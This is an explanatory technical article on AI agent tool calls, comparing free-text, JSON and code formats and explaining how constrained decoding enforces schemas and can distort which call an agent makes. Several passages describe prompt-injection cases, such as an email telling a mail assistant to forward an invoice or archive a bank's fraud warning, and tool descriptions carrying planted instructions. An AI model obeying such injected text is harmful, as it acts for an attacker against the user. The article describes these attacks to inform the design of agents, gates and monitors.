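# Free-text and schema-constrained tool calls: what each does for the reliability, monitoring and security of AI agents

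## How a model's output becomes an action

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act, for instance by reading a mailbox, querying a database or booking a flight. The model produces only text. Other software reads the text, determines the requested action and carries it out. The text is sometimes ordinary prose that the software has to interpret, but more often it is a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given values. Developers can declare in advance which fields a tool call must have, and they can also prevent the model from writing a call that breaks the declaration. These choices affect how reliably an agent works, how easily someone can check what it is about to do, and how easily an attacker can hijack it.

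### One request from start to finish

A mail assistant might have three tools. `archive_mail` moves a message out of the inbox, `delete_account` permanently closes the user's account, and `send_mail(to, body)` sends a message, with the recipient and text as its arguments. The application also shows the assistant each incoming message so that it can handle the mail. The user tells the assistant to ask Anya whether she is free for coffee next Friday.

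The application sends this request to the model along with a description of the three tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the company inserts such descriptions into the system message, the standing instructions that accompany a conversation. Tool definitions are therefore more text for the model to read, and developers pay for them as input.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, the software picks a token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. By default any token can come next, so a model can put a curly brace where none belongs, as OpenAI pointed out in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024).

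A parser, which is a program that turns text into a structure other programs can use, then converts the output into the name of a tool and a set of arguments. If it finds a call to `send_mail`, the application runs that function. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* explains that the model does not run functions itself. Because ordinary software always runs between the model's text and the sent message, a developer can put checks there.

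Last, the application adds the result ("sent", or an error message) to the context, which is everything the model reads before it writes its next token. The model then either replies to the user or calls another tool, which repeats the loop.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) formalized this loop in *ReAct*. At step $t$ the agent has the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action, and it picks its next action from a distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. Observations can come from the user or from the outside world. Once the mail assistant has read a message, the sender's words and the user's words are in the same sequence, and the formula doesn't mark whose words carry authority. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email that tells the assistant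 to forward the latest invoice to a new address. OpenAI acknowledged the problem on the day it launched its tool-calling interface. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) mentioned a working exploit in which text returned by a tool led the model to take actions nobody had asked for.

### Declaring what a call may contain

Most tool calls today use JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs field names with values inside curly braces. JSON Schema is a companion notation for stating which fields a piece of JSON must have and what values each may take. A declaration of `send_mail` could look like this:

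```json
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "description": "Send a message from the user's account",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   {"type": "string"},
      "body": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A valid call contains both fields and no others, and each field holds text. A typed call is one whose arguments a developer has declared in this way.

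The `to` field above accepts any text, including a stranger's address. A developer can restrict it with an enum, a field that accepts only values from a fixed list, such as the addresses in the user's address book. OpenAI recommends using enums and careful structure to rule out nonsensical calls. Its example is a light switch with separate `on` and `off` fields, which permits a call that sets both to true. The `body` field can't be restricted to a fixed list because the assistant has to be able to write something new there, so it stays free text under any schema.

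### The same action in five forms

The coffee invitation can reach the parser in any of the following ways.

| Form | What the model writes | What is guaranteed, and by whom |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | I'll write to anya@example.com and ask about coffee on Friday. | Nothing |
| JSON requested in the prompt | `{"tool": "send_mail", "to": "anya@example.com", "body": "Coffee on Friday?"}` | Nothing; the prompt only asks |
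| Native tool call | A call to `send_mail` with the same two arguments, in the syntax the provider trained the model to use | The provider's software hands over any call it recognises separately from prose; fit with the schema is best effort |
| Enforced tool call | The same text as a native call | The decoder guarantees that a completed call names a real tool and fits its schema |
| Code | `send_mail(to="anya@example.com", body="Coffee on Friday?")` | The language interpreter refuses text that is not a valid program |

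When a model requests an action in prose, a program has to work out that "I'll write to" means `send_mail` and distinguish a firm request from a passing thought. Developers usually make this easier by asking for a fixed pattern. Yao and colleagues had their model look things up in Wikipedia by writing `search[entity]` or `lookup[string]`, and finish with `finish[answer]`, which a few lines of code can match. The model can still depart from the pattern, and the matching rules can matter a great deal. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, generated answers to 1,319 mathematics problems once and scored the same text with three different extraction rules. Measured accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. The test used mathematics answers rather than tool calls, but a parser that searches free text for calls makes the same kind of guess.

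Asking for JSON in the prompt makes the output more regular, but the parser can still need several fallbacks. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system that runs engineering simulations, reports that one family of models wrote its tool calls as JSON inside the ordinary reply. The system's parser makes up to four attempts: it reads the whole reply as JSON, then looks inside a code block, then takes the first stretch of text between braces, and finally repairs cut-off JSON by adding the missing brackets. That last step would be risky in a mail assistant, because if the model's output stops mid-sentence, the repair can produce a complete-looking call with half a message in `body`.

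For native tool calls, the provider has trained the model on the call syntax, and the provider's software delivers the call in a separate field. Training makes valid calls likely but not certain. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* lists errors that can still occur, such as the text `"2"` where a function needs the number 2, or a missing required field. OpenAI reported that in its own 2024 test of complicated schemas, a model trained to follow such schemas complied 93% of the time.

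With enforcement, the same model reached 100%. Enforcement uses constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema at each step. The guarantee therefore comes from the decoder (the software that picks the tokens) rather than from the model. It doesn't hold if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before the call is complete. In a log, an enforced call looks identical to a native call that happened to follow the schema.

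Code is the least constrained of the structured forms and the most expressive. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had models act by writing Python, so a single action could contain loops, conditions and stored results. The mail assistant could archive forty newsletters with a three-line loop, where JSON would take forty separate calls. The interpreter catches broken syntax before anything runs, but a misspelt argument on the last line causes an error only when execution reaches it, and by then the script may have sent thirty messages.

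The boundary between code and typed calls is also less firm than it looks in the table. OpenAI's 2023 announcement includes the example `sql_query(query: string)`, a typed call whose only argument is a database command. The schema accepts any text, so a command that deletes customer records is as valid as one that counts customers.

### From text patterns to enforced schemas

In 2022, ReAct-style agents relied on text patterns and worked examples in the prompt. In June 2023, OpenAI released models fine-tuned to recognise when a function was needed and to write matching JSON. The blogger Simon Willison described the feature at launch as essentially the ReAct pattern, and *Notation Matters* (2026) traces the convention that most providers now follow to that release. Later in 2023, OpenAI added JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but, according to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, does not ensure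 that the JSON fits a particular schema. OpenAI added schema enforcement in August 2024, and Anthropic released its version as a public beta in November 2025, according to its *Structured outputs* page. Throughout this period, some have favoured having models write code instead. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) argues that JSON calls are a design choice rather than a necessity for a model that can write programs.

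In 2026 the main providers all offer schema enforcement, but developers sometimes have to turn it on, so knowing that an agent "uses function calling" is not enough to tell whether its schema is enforced. OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, tries to convert each schema to strict mode and falls back to best effort if it cannot, while the older Chat Completions interface stays non-strict unless the developer opts in. Anthropic enforces a schema when the developer sets `strict: true`, but rejects that setting on its ready-made toolsets for operating a computer or a browser. Google promises adherence in two of its modes, but not in the one that applies by default when an application declares only its own functions. Enforcement also varies for developers who run open models themselves. *Tool Calling*, the guide for the widely used serving program vLLM, states that a call the developer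 has made compulsory will fit its schema, whereas in automatic mode the model writes freely and a parser extracts the calls afterwards. The guide also describes a strict setting for individual tools, which whoever runs the server can switch off for all of them at once.

### Four questions about control

People who want a "controllable" agent may have any of several properties in mind, and it is possible to test each of them separately:

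1. Does the call parse and fit its schema?
2. Is it the right call, with the right values, or rightly no call at all?
3. Can a gate or a monitor judge it? A gate is software between model and tool that allows or blocks each call by fixed rules. A monitor is a person or another model that reads the agent's record and judges whether its actions are acceptable.
4. Can an outsider redirect it?

A call can parse and still have the wrong function or arguments. Verma tested this on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, wrote valid calls every time, but only about 55% of those calls were correct, and enforcing the schema changed neither figure. For a third model, Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls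 rose only from 52% to 57.5%. Verma attributes most of that gain in correctness to calls that had the right content but were badly formatted. When no tool suited the request, Mistral-7B called one anyway more than half the time.

Larger models choose tools better, and in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) judge leading systems to be comparatively strong at single-step tool selection. But choosing the right call is still a different problem from writing a valid one. Of the seven common tool-use errors the review cites, an enforced schema can rule out invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and invalid formatting. It can't prevent wrong values, missing calls or needless repeats. In a small pilot reported in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) similarly found that schemas reduced misuse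 of the interface but not valid calls that misused the tools. The agent completed no task in any condition, so the pilot is weak evidence.

A call can fail to parse even when the model has chosen the right action. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that altered tool definitions, for example by merging tools. The researchers scored the same episodes twice, once rejecting every call that broke the new schema and once running each such call as the original action it stood for. With fully merged tools, the success rate of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was 69 percentage points higher under the second method. Someone who saw only the first score could wrongly conclude that the model was unable to do the tasks.

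Even when a call is correct, a gate may still lack the information it needs to decide whether to allow it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends an email tool that separates drafting from sending, internal from external recipients, and recipients the user approved from recipients the model inferred. `send_mail(to, body)` makes none of these distinctions. A gate can check from the address whether Anya is a colleague, but the call doesn't show whether the user named her or the model guessed. A correct Python loop over forty messages is even harder to check, because the individual calls don't exist until the program runs. Schemas can also become outdated. If someone changes `archive_mail` so that it deletes old messages, every call will still match the schema and look like harmless filing to a monitor reading the log.

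Even when a gate can easily judge a call, an outsider may have chosen it. For example, a thief about to empty a user's bank account might send an email with a hidden instruction to archive anything from the bank. The assistant then calls `archive_mail` on the bank's fraud warning. The gate allows the call because it parses, any sensible rule would class the tool as harmless, and the call specifies the action but not who prompted it. The assistant might have passed every accuracy test if none of them included hostile mail. An attacker can also put instructions in the schema itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes malicious tools whose descriptions contain instructions to the model, which is a real concern when an application loads its tools from someone else's server.

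Typed arguments can limit what an injected instruction achieves, as the address-book enum does for `send_mail`, but providers do not rely on them alone. In 2023, OpenAI advised developers to have the user confirm an action such as sending an email before it runs, and Google still gives similar advice for calls with serious consequences.

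## Enforcing a schema while the model writes

Constrained decoding usually adds little computation, but it also affects which call the agent makes, and that call can be worse than the error the constraint prevents.

### From a schema to a mask

Before generation starts, an engine (the software that does the enforcing) compiles the schema into an automaton or a grammar, which it can follow one character at a time. It then repeats the same steps for every token:

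1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
2. The engine works out which tokens may come next. A token passes if the text so far, with that token added, is still the beginning of at least one complete valid call.
3. The engine sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens and appends it, and the engine updates its position in the schema.

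*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), which applies the method to web service calls, describes the result of the second step as a list with a one or a zero for each token, usually called a mask. If the mail assistant has written `{"to": "anya@example.com"`, the mask blocks a closing brace because the call doesn't yet have the `body` field that the schema requires.

In symbols, let $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that the model gives token $x_t$ after the text $x_{<t}$. Let $L$ be the set of complete valid calls and $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$ the set of all their beginnings. The decoder then samples from

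$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbb{1}[x_{<t}x_t \in \mathrm{Pref}(L)]}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbb{1}[x_{<t}v \in \mathrm{Pref}(L)]}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The odds between legal tokens stay the same. If the model gives 0.6 to an illegal token and 0.3 and 0.1 to two legal ones, the legal ones end up with 0.75 and 0.25.

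All this requires access to the model's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that services such as OpenAI's did not provide that access, so developers who used hosted models had to wait for the providers to build enforcement.

The mask ensures that the model can always finish a valid call, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) mentions outputs that keep opening brackets without ever closing them. A free-text field such as `body` can also run on until the output reaches its length limit.

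### Automata, stacks and awkward tokens

A finite automaton is a fixed set of states connected by arrows, with each arrow labelled with a character. For the name of a tool, the mail assistant's automaton has a starting state with arrows for `a`, `d` and `s`, and each arrow leads into the spelling of one tool. Any regular expression (a text pattern such as "four digits, a hyphen, two digits") translates into a finite automaton. So does the whole schema of `send_mail`, because its fields nest only to a fixed depth.

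JSON can be nested to any depth. A mail-filter tool, for example, might accept conditions that contain further conditions, joined by "and" or "or". Before allowing a closing bracket, the engine must keep track of how many brackets are open and of which kind. An automaton with a hundred states can't distinguish a hundred and one depths. The engine therefore needs a stack, a list that gains an entry when a bracket opens and loses its latest entry when one closes. An automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton. It can follow a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules that may refer to themselves, as the rule for a condition does here.

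Token boundaries come from the model's vocabulary, not the grammar, so one token can span more than one grammar rule. For example, the single token `"}` can end the text of a message and close the call. Before allowing it, the engine has to leave the rule for strings, return to the rule for the enclosing object, and check that the object is complete. If the structure is nested, whether the token is allowed can depend on the whole stack.

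A token can also be smaller than a grammar symbol. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula language with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. After the model writes the tokens `b` and `v`, only these three operators are possible, but the parser has not moved because it advances only on complete operators. The engine therefore needs a second component, the lexer, to track its place within an unfinished symbol. An engine that gets these boundaries wrong may block a legal call or let an illegal one through.

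### Keeping the cost low

Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, so testing every token from scratch at each step would slow generation considerably. Outlines, an open-source library by Willard and Louf, does the testing in advance for patterns that a finite automaton can express. It builds an index of the tokens allowed in each state, then looks up the current state during generation. Building the index delays the first token.

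A complete index is impossible with a stack, because the stack can grow without limit. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) instead tests most tokens in advance. These tokens either stay within the current grammar rule or open a new rule inside it, so their legality depends only on the top of the stack. Only tokens that run past the end of the current rule, as `"}` does, need the whole stack. For the model Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens fall into this group, and XGrammar cuts the number to 120 by also calculating in advance what text can follow each rule. The engine does the remaining work while the graphics processor runs the model, and Dong and colleagues report almost no loss of speed.

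This preparation is worthwhile when many requests share a schema. Agents are a harder case because an application may load new tools in the middle of a task. *XGrammar-2* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the original engine, which has to compile every grammar ahead of time. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) describes a method that does the preparation 17.71 times faster than existing approaches by analysing the model's vocabulary and the grammar's symbols together.

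*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tests tokens one at a time instead of building a mask. The method draws a token from the model's probabilities and tests whether it is legal. If it is illegal, the method removes it and draws again. The result follows the same distribution as a full mask, and a model that usually picks legal tokens needs very few tests. The test can be any program, whereas Outlines and XGrammar need a pattern or grammar they can analyse in advance.

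Enforcement can save time when the schema allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a field name, because an engine can append that text without running the model for each token.

### How a mask can turn an error into a harmful call

The formula for $q$ leaves out how likely the model is to complete a valid call after each token. For example, suppose the user asks the mail assistant to get rid of an unfinished message, which none of its three tools can do. The model gives the token `delete` a probability of 0.9 and `archive` a probability of 0.1. After `delete`, it would write `_draft` 99% of the time, although there is no `delete_draft` tool, and `_account` 1% of the time. After `archive`, it would write `_mail` 90% of the time and otherwise complete the name of a tool that doesn't exist.

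At the first step, the mask allows both tokens because each begins the name of a real tool. If the model writes `delete`, the mask blocks `_draft` at the second step. This leaves only `_account`, and rescaling raises its probability from 0.01 to 1.

| Tool named | No enforcement | Token mask | Conditioned on whole valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_draft` (does not exist) | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
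| `delete_account` | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.091 |
| `archive_mail` | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.909 |
| `archive_…` (does not exist) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Without enforcement, the assistant would have named a non-existent tool about nine times in ten, and the application would have returned an error instead of deleting the account. The mask turns nearly all of those errors into valid calls to `delete_account`, making that call a hundred times as likely as before. If the software always takes the most probable token, which is a common setting, the assistant deletes the account every time.

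The last column instead takes the model's probability for each complete valid call and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. `delete_account` has $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ and `archive_mail` has $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so the share of `delete_account` is $0.009 / 0.099$, or about 0.09. That is much lower than 0.9 but still ten times the figure without enforcement, because this rule also forces a call when the assistant should have declined to make one.

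The same problem can affect arguments. If an enum restricts `to` to the user's address book, and the user asks the assistant to write to Andre, who isn't in it, the model may start writing `andre` and find that the mask allows only `andrea@example.com`. A payment tool with an enforced maximum of 100 could turn a request for 500 into a payment of 50, because the mask blocks another zero after `50`. An ordinary validator would have rejected the original value in both cases.

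Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in Mixtral in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only `00000` and five-digit strings that start with 1. Under the mask, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. About half of all outputs began with 0, after which the grammar allowed only `00000`.

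Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, tested Qwen3-8B on JSON schemas small enough to list every valid output. One schema allowed three status values. Conditioning on the whole output being valid, "error" should have appeared 8.8% of the time, but a masked decoder produced it 26.8% of the time. With another schema, the value `b` should have appeared in 1.7% of outputs but appeared in 43.8%. The schemas accepted only one exact spelling of each output, so even different spacing counted as invalid, which probably makes the gap larger than it would be with a more permissive production schema.

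The formula also implies a limit on how much damage a mask can do. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a legal token, so every valid call is at least as likely with the mask as without it. If the model would write a valid call with probability $Z$ unaided, the mask can redistribute only the remaining $1 - Z$, so it cannot raise the probability of any one call by more than that. In the mail example, $1 - Z$ is 0.901. For the OpenAI model that followed complicated schemas 93% of the time, the increase would average at most seven percentage points over those test prompts. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that the distortion depends on how much probability the model gives to valid continuations.

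A low average is only partly reassuring, though. $Z$ tends to be small when the request fits none of the tools or needs a value the schema excludes, and a forced call is most likely to be wrong in those cases.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) presents a proof that masking does no harm when the prompt and the expected format stay the same. The inequality above shows why. If a correct answer is valid, the mask can only make it more likely. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes most of the reasoning accuracy that models lose under format requirements to the prompt and only a minor part to the decoder. But benchmarks usually score malformed and wrong answers alike, as zero, whereas in an agent a malformed call leads to a retry and a wrong call may lose the user an account. The inequality also applies to harmful calls that are valid, so the mask can only make those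 more likely too.

### Sampling from whole valid calls

Park and colleagues gave the name grammar-aligned decoding to the task of sampling from the distribution in the table's last column:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x \in L]}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\mathbb{1}[x' \in L]}$$

To sample from it one token at a time, a decoder has to weight each token by its prospects:

$$p^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot c(x_{\le t})$$

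Here $c(x_{\le t})$ is the probability that the model, continuing without a mask, would produce a valid call. Park and colleagues call this probability expected future grammaticality. In the mail example it is 0.01 after `delete` and 0.9 after `archive`. Ordinary masking in effect replaces $c$ with 1 wherever $c$ is above zero. Nie and colleagues show that this does no harm at a given step if and only if $c$ is the same for every legal token.

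Calculating $c$ exactly is hard because it is a sum over every valid continuation, and there can be astronomically many. For a grammar alone, a program can compute such sums efficiently by solving each part once and reusing the result. This doesn't work with a language model because the probability of each token depends on all the text before it, so a result for one context doesn't carry over to another. Nie and colleagues prove that the exact calculation is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which means that no efficient method is known. It remains #P-hard even if a trivial model that ignores context replaces the neural network.

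One exact method avoids computing $c$ by letting the model write freely, discarding invalid outputs and keeping the first valid one. This takes about ten attempts on average in the mail example, but it is impractical for stricter grammars. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test scripts for a database program, and only 2 of 500 samples satisfied the grammar.

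ASAp, the method Park and colleagues proposed, starts with ordinary masking and learns from each sample. Suppose its first draw in the mail example is `delete_account`. ASAp records that the mask blocked 99% of the probability after `delete` and lowers its estimate of $c$ there from 1 to 0.01. In the second draw, `delete` has a weight of 0.009 against 0.1 for `archive`, so its probability is about 0.08. Once a draw has explored `archive` too, the probability of `delete` settles at the correct value of 0.09.

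Real grammars have far more branches, and convergence can be slow. On one string-manipulation task, ASAp produced a correct program in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, against 12 for masking. On another, it produced 69, against 363 for masking. ASAp's first sample is also no better than a masked one, which is a serious drawback for an agent that acts on the first call it writes.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues begin with a masked sample and revise it. They cut the sample at a random point, or discard it entirely, and have the model write a new ending under the mask. A rule then decides whether the new version $y$ replaces the old version $x$. If each revision starts from scratch, the probability of accepting it is

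$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y)\,q(x)}{p(x)\,q(y)}\right\}$$

The unmanageable sum cancels out of this fraction. In the mail example, the ratio for a switch from `delete_account` to `archive_mail` is $(0.09 \times 0.9)/(0.009 \times 0.1) = 90$, so the sampler always accepts it. It accepts the reverse switch one time in ninety. But the mask proposes `archive_mail` only a tenth of the time, so the chance of `delete_account` falls slowly and is still about 0.34 after ten revisions.

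Sequential Monte Carlo, which Lipkin and colleagues use, writes several drafts at once. At each step it weights every draft by the share of the model's probability that fell on legal tokens, and it occasionally drops low-weight drafts and copies high-weight ones. A draft that starts with `delete` gets a weight of 0.01 at the next token, so it will probably be dropped.

Other methods also reduce the computation needed. Parys and colleagues discard invalid outputs, but record every illegal continuation they find so that the sampler never tries it again. Their samples are exact, and the acceptance rate rises as the sampler runs. Like several of these methods, theirs suits tasks that need many varied samples from one prompt, such as generating inputs to test a program, whereas an agent usually needs only one call before its context changes.

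Özgü and colleagues train a small model beforehand, once for each grammar, to estimate $c$ from the engine's current position and the next token. Averaged over their test grammars, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking did, as measured by KL divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long. Its weakness for tool calls is that the estimate doesn't take into account what the user asked for. `delete` gets the same estimate whether the user wants to discard a draft, when its prospects are poor, or close the account, when they are good. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the main model with the mask in place and rewards good complete outputs.

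When there are only a few options, the software doesn't need to approximate. It can score the full name of each of the three mail tools and choose among them in proportion to the scores. Nie and colleagues consider exact correction practical for schemas made up largely of enums. In a test on four small schemas, exact correction cut the average total variation distance from the target (the largest difference in the probability of any event) from 0.350 to 0.017 and slowed generation from 91.7 to 81.1 tokens per second. Long free-text fields and unlimited nesting still require approximation.

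Even exact sampling leaves a 9% chance of deleting the account. For an agent with dangerous tools, detecting that the mask is forcing a choice may be more useful than making the forced choice more faithfully. Lipkin and colleagues point out that a very small share of probability on legal tokens marks a dead end. A developer who controls the decoder could log this share and, if the mask blocks 99% of the probability partway through a tool's name, have the agent stop and ask the user. This would cause some false alarms, since the share also drops when the model merely prefers different spacing.

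Tool names matter too. If no tool's name began with `delete`, the mask would block that token at the first step, and the request to discard a draft could not turn into a call that closes the account.

### Schemas that engines cannot enforce

Engines support only some of JSON Schema's many features. *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a NeurIPS 2025 study, tested 9,558 real-world schemas and found that some popular engines covered as few as 50% of them. A simpler procedure covered 95%. It lets the model write, runs a validator over the result, and returns any errors to the model for another try. This typically took one to three seconds longer per schema.

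The study gives several reasons for the gap. Engines have trouble with tokens that cross the boundaries between grammar symbols, and some schemas produce more states than an engine can handle. Others contain rules that no context-free grammar can express, such as `uniqueItems`, which requires every entry in a list to be different. If the entries are free text of any length, an engine would have to compare each new entry with all the earlier ones, which it cannot do with only a stack. A validator can make these comparisons because it checks the finished list.

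Enforcement can still be useful despite these figures. Models are trained on an enormous amount of JSON, which the study suggests may favour the simpler procedure. With an unfamiliar format, a model might need many more attempts. If the engine fully supports the schema, a mask produces the correct format on the first attempt, provided the model finishes the call.

An engine that doesn't support a schema feature can reject the schema, or accept it and leave that feature unenforced. The second is more dangerous because the developer may never find out. If an engine ignores `maximum: 100` on a payment tool, every call will parse and most amounts will be sensible, but a payment can still exceed 100.

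Hosted strict modes can leave the same kind of gap. The best-effort fallback in OpenAI's Responses API is one example. Formats other than JSON have less support. Of the commercial services Lee and colleagues tested, only OpenAI's could enforce XML, Markdown or LaTeX.

A provider's list of supported features can change, so it's worth testing the rules that matter most. To test a payment limit, a developer can tell the model to send 500, an amount over the limit, and check the amount in the call. If the call contains 500, the decoder doesn't enforce the limit. A smaller amount is less conclusive, since the model may have chosen it without any mask. Whether or not strict mode is on, running an ordinary validator on every finished call before the tool runs catches values that break the schema, but it can't catch a payment of 50 that should have been 500.

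## Choosing an action format: free text, JSON or code

Schema enforcement is an option only if the developer has the model write JSON. The mail assistant could instead name its tools in prose or write a short program. Direct comparisons of these formats have conflicting headline results. Prose beat JSON by a wide margin in two studies, while code matched or beat JSON for most models in another. But nearly every comparison changed something besides the format, such as the instructions in the prompt or the number of calls the model could make at once. Allowing for those differences, code seems to have an advantage when a task combines many calls. For a single call, the model's familiarity with a format seems to matter more than the format itself.

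### Choosing tools from a checklist

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, proposed replacing JSON calls with a checklist in ordinary language. The model thinks about the request, then writes down every available tool with YES or NO beside it. A parser runs the tools marked YES, and a second model call writes the reply to the user. For the coffee invitation, the mail assistant would write something like this:

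```
Thinking: The user wants to invite Anya for coffee.
Archive mail -- NO
Delete account -- NO
Send mail -- YES
Assessment finished.
```

Johnson and colleagues compared the checklist with each provider's native tool calls in 6,400 trials across ten models. They tested two scenarios. In one, a customer service agent for a music venue had seven tools, and in the other, a mental health agent had eight. Each scenario had 16 test messages, and an answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the expected set of tools. Average accuracy was 69.1% with native calls and 87.5% with the checklist, a gain of 18.4 percentage points. Much of the gain came from Kimi K2, which rose from 39.7% to 90.0%, and Llama 4 Scout, which rose from 38.4% to 71.9%. The other eight models gained about 12.5 points on average.

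The result applies to selecting tools, not to writing complete calls, because none of the tools took arguments. The checklist above records that the assistant should send a message, but it has no place for Anya's address or the text. A developer would need another step to obtain them, and would have to choose a format for that step too.

The proposed design also makes tool selection a separate step, so the model doesn't have to choose tools and compose a reply at the same time. Johnson and colleagues list this among their explanations for the gain. However, their published prompts show that the native-call condition had the same separate step. In both conditions, the model assisted the agent that talks to the customer, so the separate step can't explain the difference. Both prompts also told the model to think before choosing, which makes a loss of reasoning under format demands a less likely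 explanation.

The checklist prompt asked which topics the message had raised or was relevant to, whereas the native-call prompt told the model to call functions only for topics that were "clearly mentioned". In one test, a customer complains that lawn seats sound expensive and wishes for some way to lower the cost. The expected answer is the discounts tool, although the customer never mentions a discount. Similarly, a mental health client who feels trapped and sees no future should trigger the safety tool without having mentioned self-harm. A model that followed the native-call prompt literally could miss both. Johnson and colleagues repeated the test with reworded prompts and still found a gain of 15.4 points, but the reworded prompts still differed in which topics they told the model to select.

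The checklist also makes the model decide about every tool. Fourteen of the 32 messages required more than one tool, and native calls failed more often on those messages. Writing out the whole list probably makes the model less likely to stop at the first match. But a JSON schema can also serve as a checklist by requiring a true-or-false field for each tool. Johnson and colleagues didn't test that version, so their results can't separate the benefit of prose from that of a checklist.

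The checklist used 31% fewer tokens overall, but this comparison needs similar caution because the native-call condition included every tool description twice, in the system prompt and in the function definitions.

In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated the experiment with their own software, 14 models and 8,560 trials. They reused the messages and tool descriptions and kept the prompts nearly the same, so any advantage from the wording would carry over. The tool calls again had no arguments. Accuracy was 62.3% with the checklist and 47.4% with native calls.

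The second figure includes a correction. If at least 70 of the 80 trials in a condition ended in an error, Somma and colleagues scored the whole condition as zero. This is reasonable, because otherwise a model that failed 76 times and got the other four answers right would score 100%. Without the correction, native calls scored 51.9%. Two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-VL, produced 627 of the 755 errors under native calling, mostly by writing invalid JSON, which constrained decoding is designed to prevent. Mistral 7B had no native tool calling. The published figures for the other 12 models average 64.6% for the checklist and 56.1% for native calls.

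Seven models took both formats in both studies, and their results agree poorly.

| Model | Johnson and colleagues: native calls, checklist | Somma and colleagues: native calls, checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3%, 94.1% | 18.8%, 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.4%, 94.7% | 69.7%, 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.2%, 87.2% | 79.5%, 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8%, 95.0% | 82.1%, 48.3% (partial data) |
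| GPT-5 | 85.9%, 92.2% | 80.3%, 81.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.6%, 82.5% | 59.4%, 79.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 39.7%, 90.0% | 67.8%, 67.2% |

Kimi K2's gain of 50 points disappeared, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain became a large loss. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 18.8% with native calls, although the software recorded no errors for it. Somma and colleagues suggest that the way they connected to the model may have caused this drop. For these three models, the effect of the checklist changed by more than 30 points between the studies, which is more than the average gain in either study. The replication supports the finding that a checklist often helps with selection, but how much it helps a given model seems to depend heavily on the setup.

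### When only the notation changes

*Notation Matters* comes closest to isolating the effect of a call's notation. It compares JSON with two more compact notations: TOON, which replaces most brackets and quotation marks with indentation and table rows, and TRON, which defines a repeated structure once and refers back to it. The tools, tasks and five open-weight model configurations stayed the same. In one experiment, the models read tool descriptions and results in a compact notation but still wrote their calls in JSON. In the other, they also wrote their calls in the compact notation.

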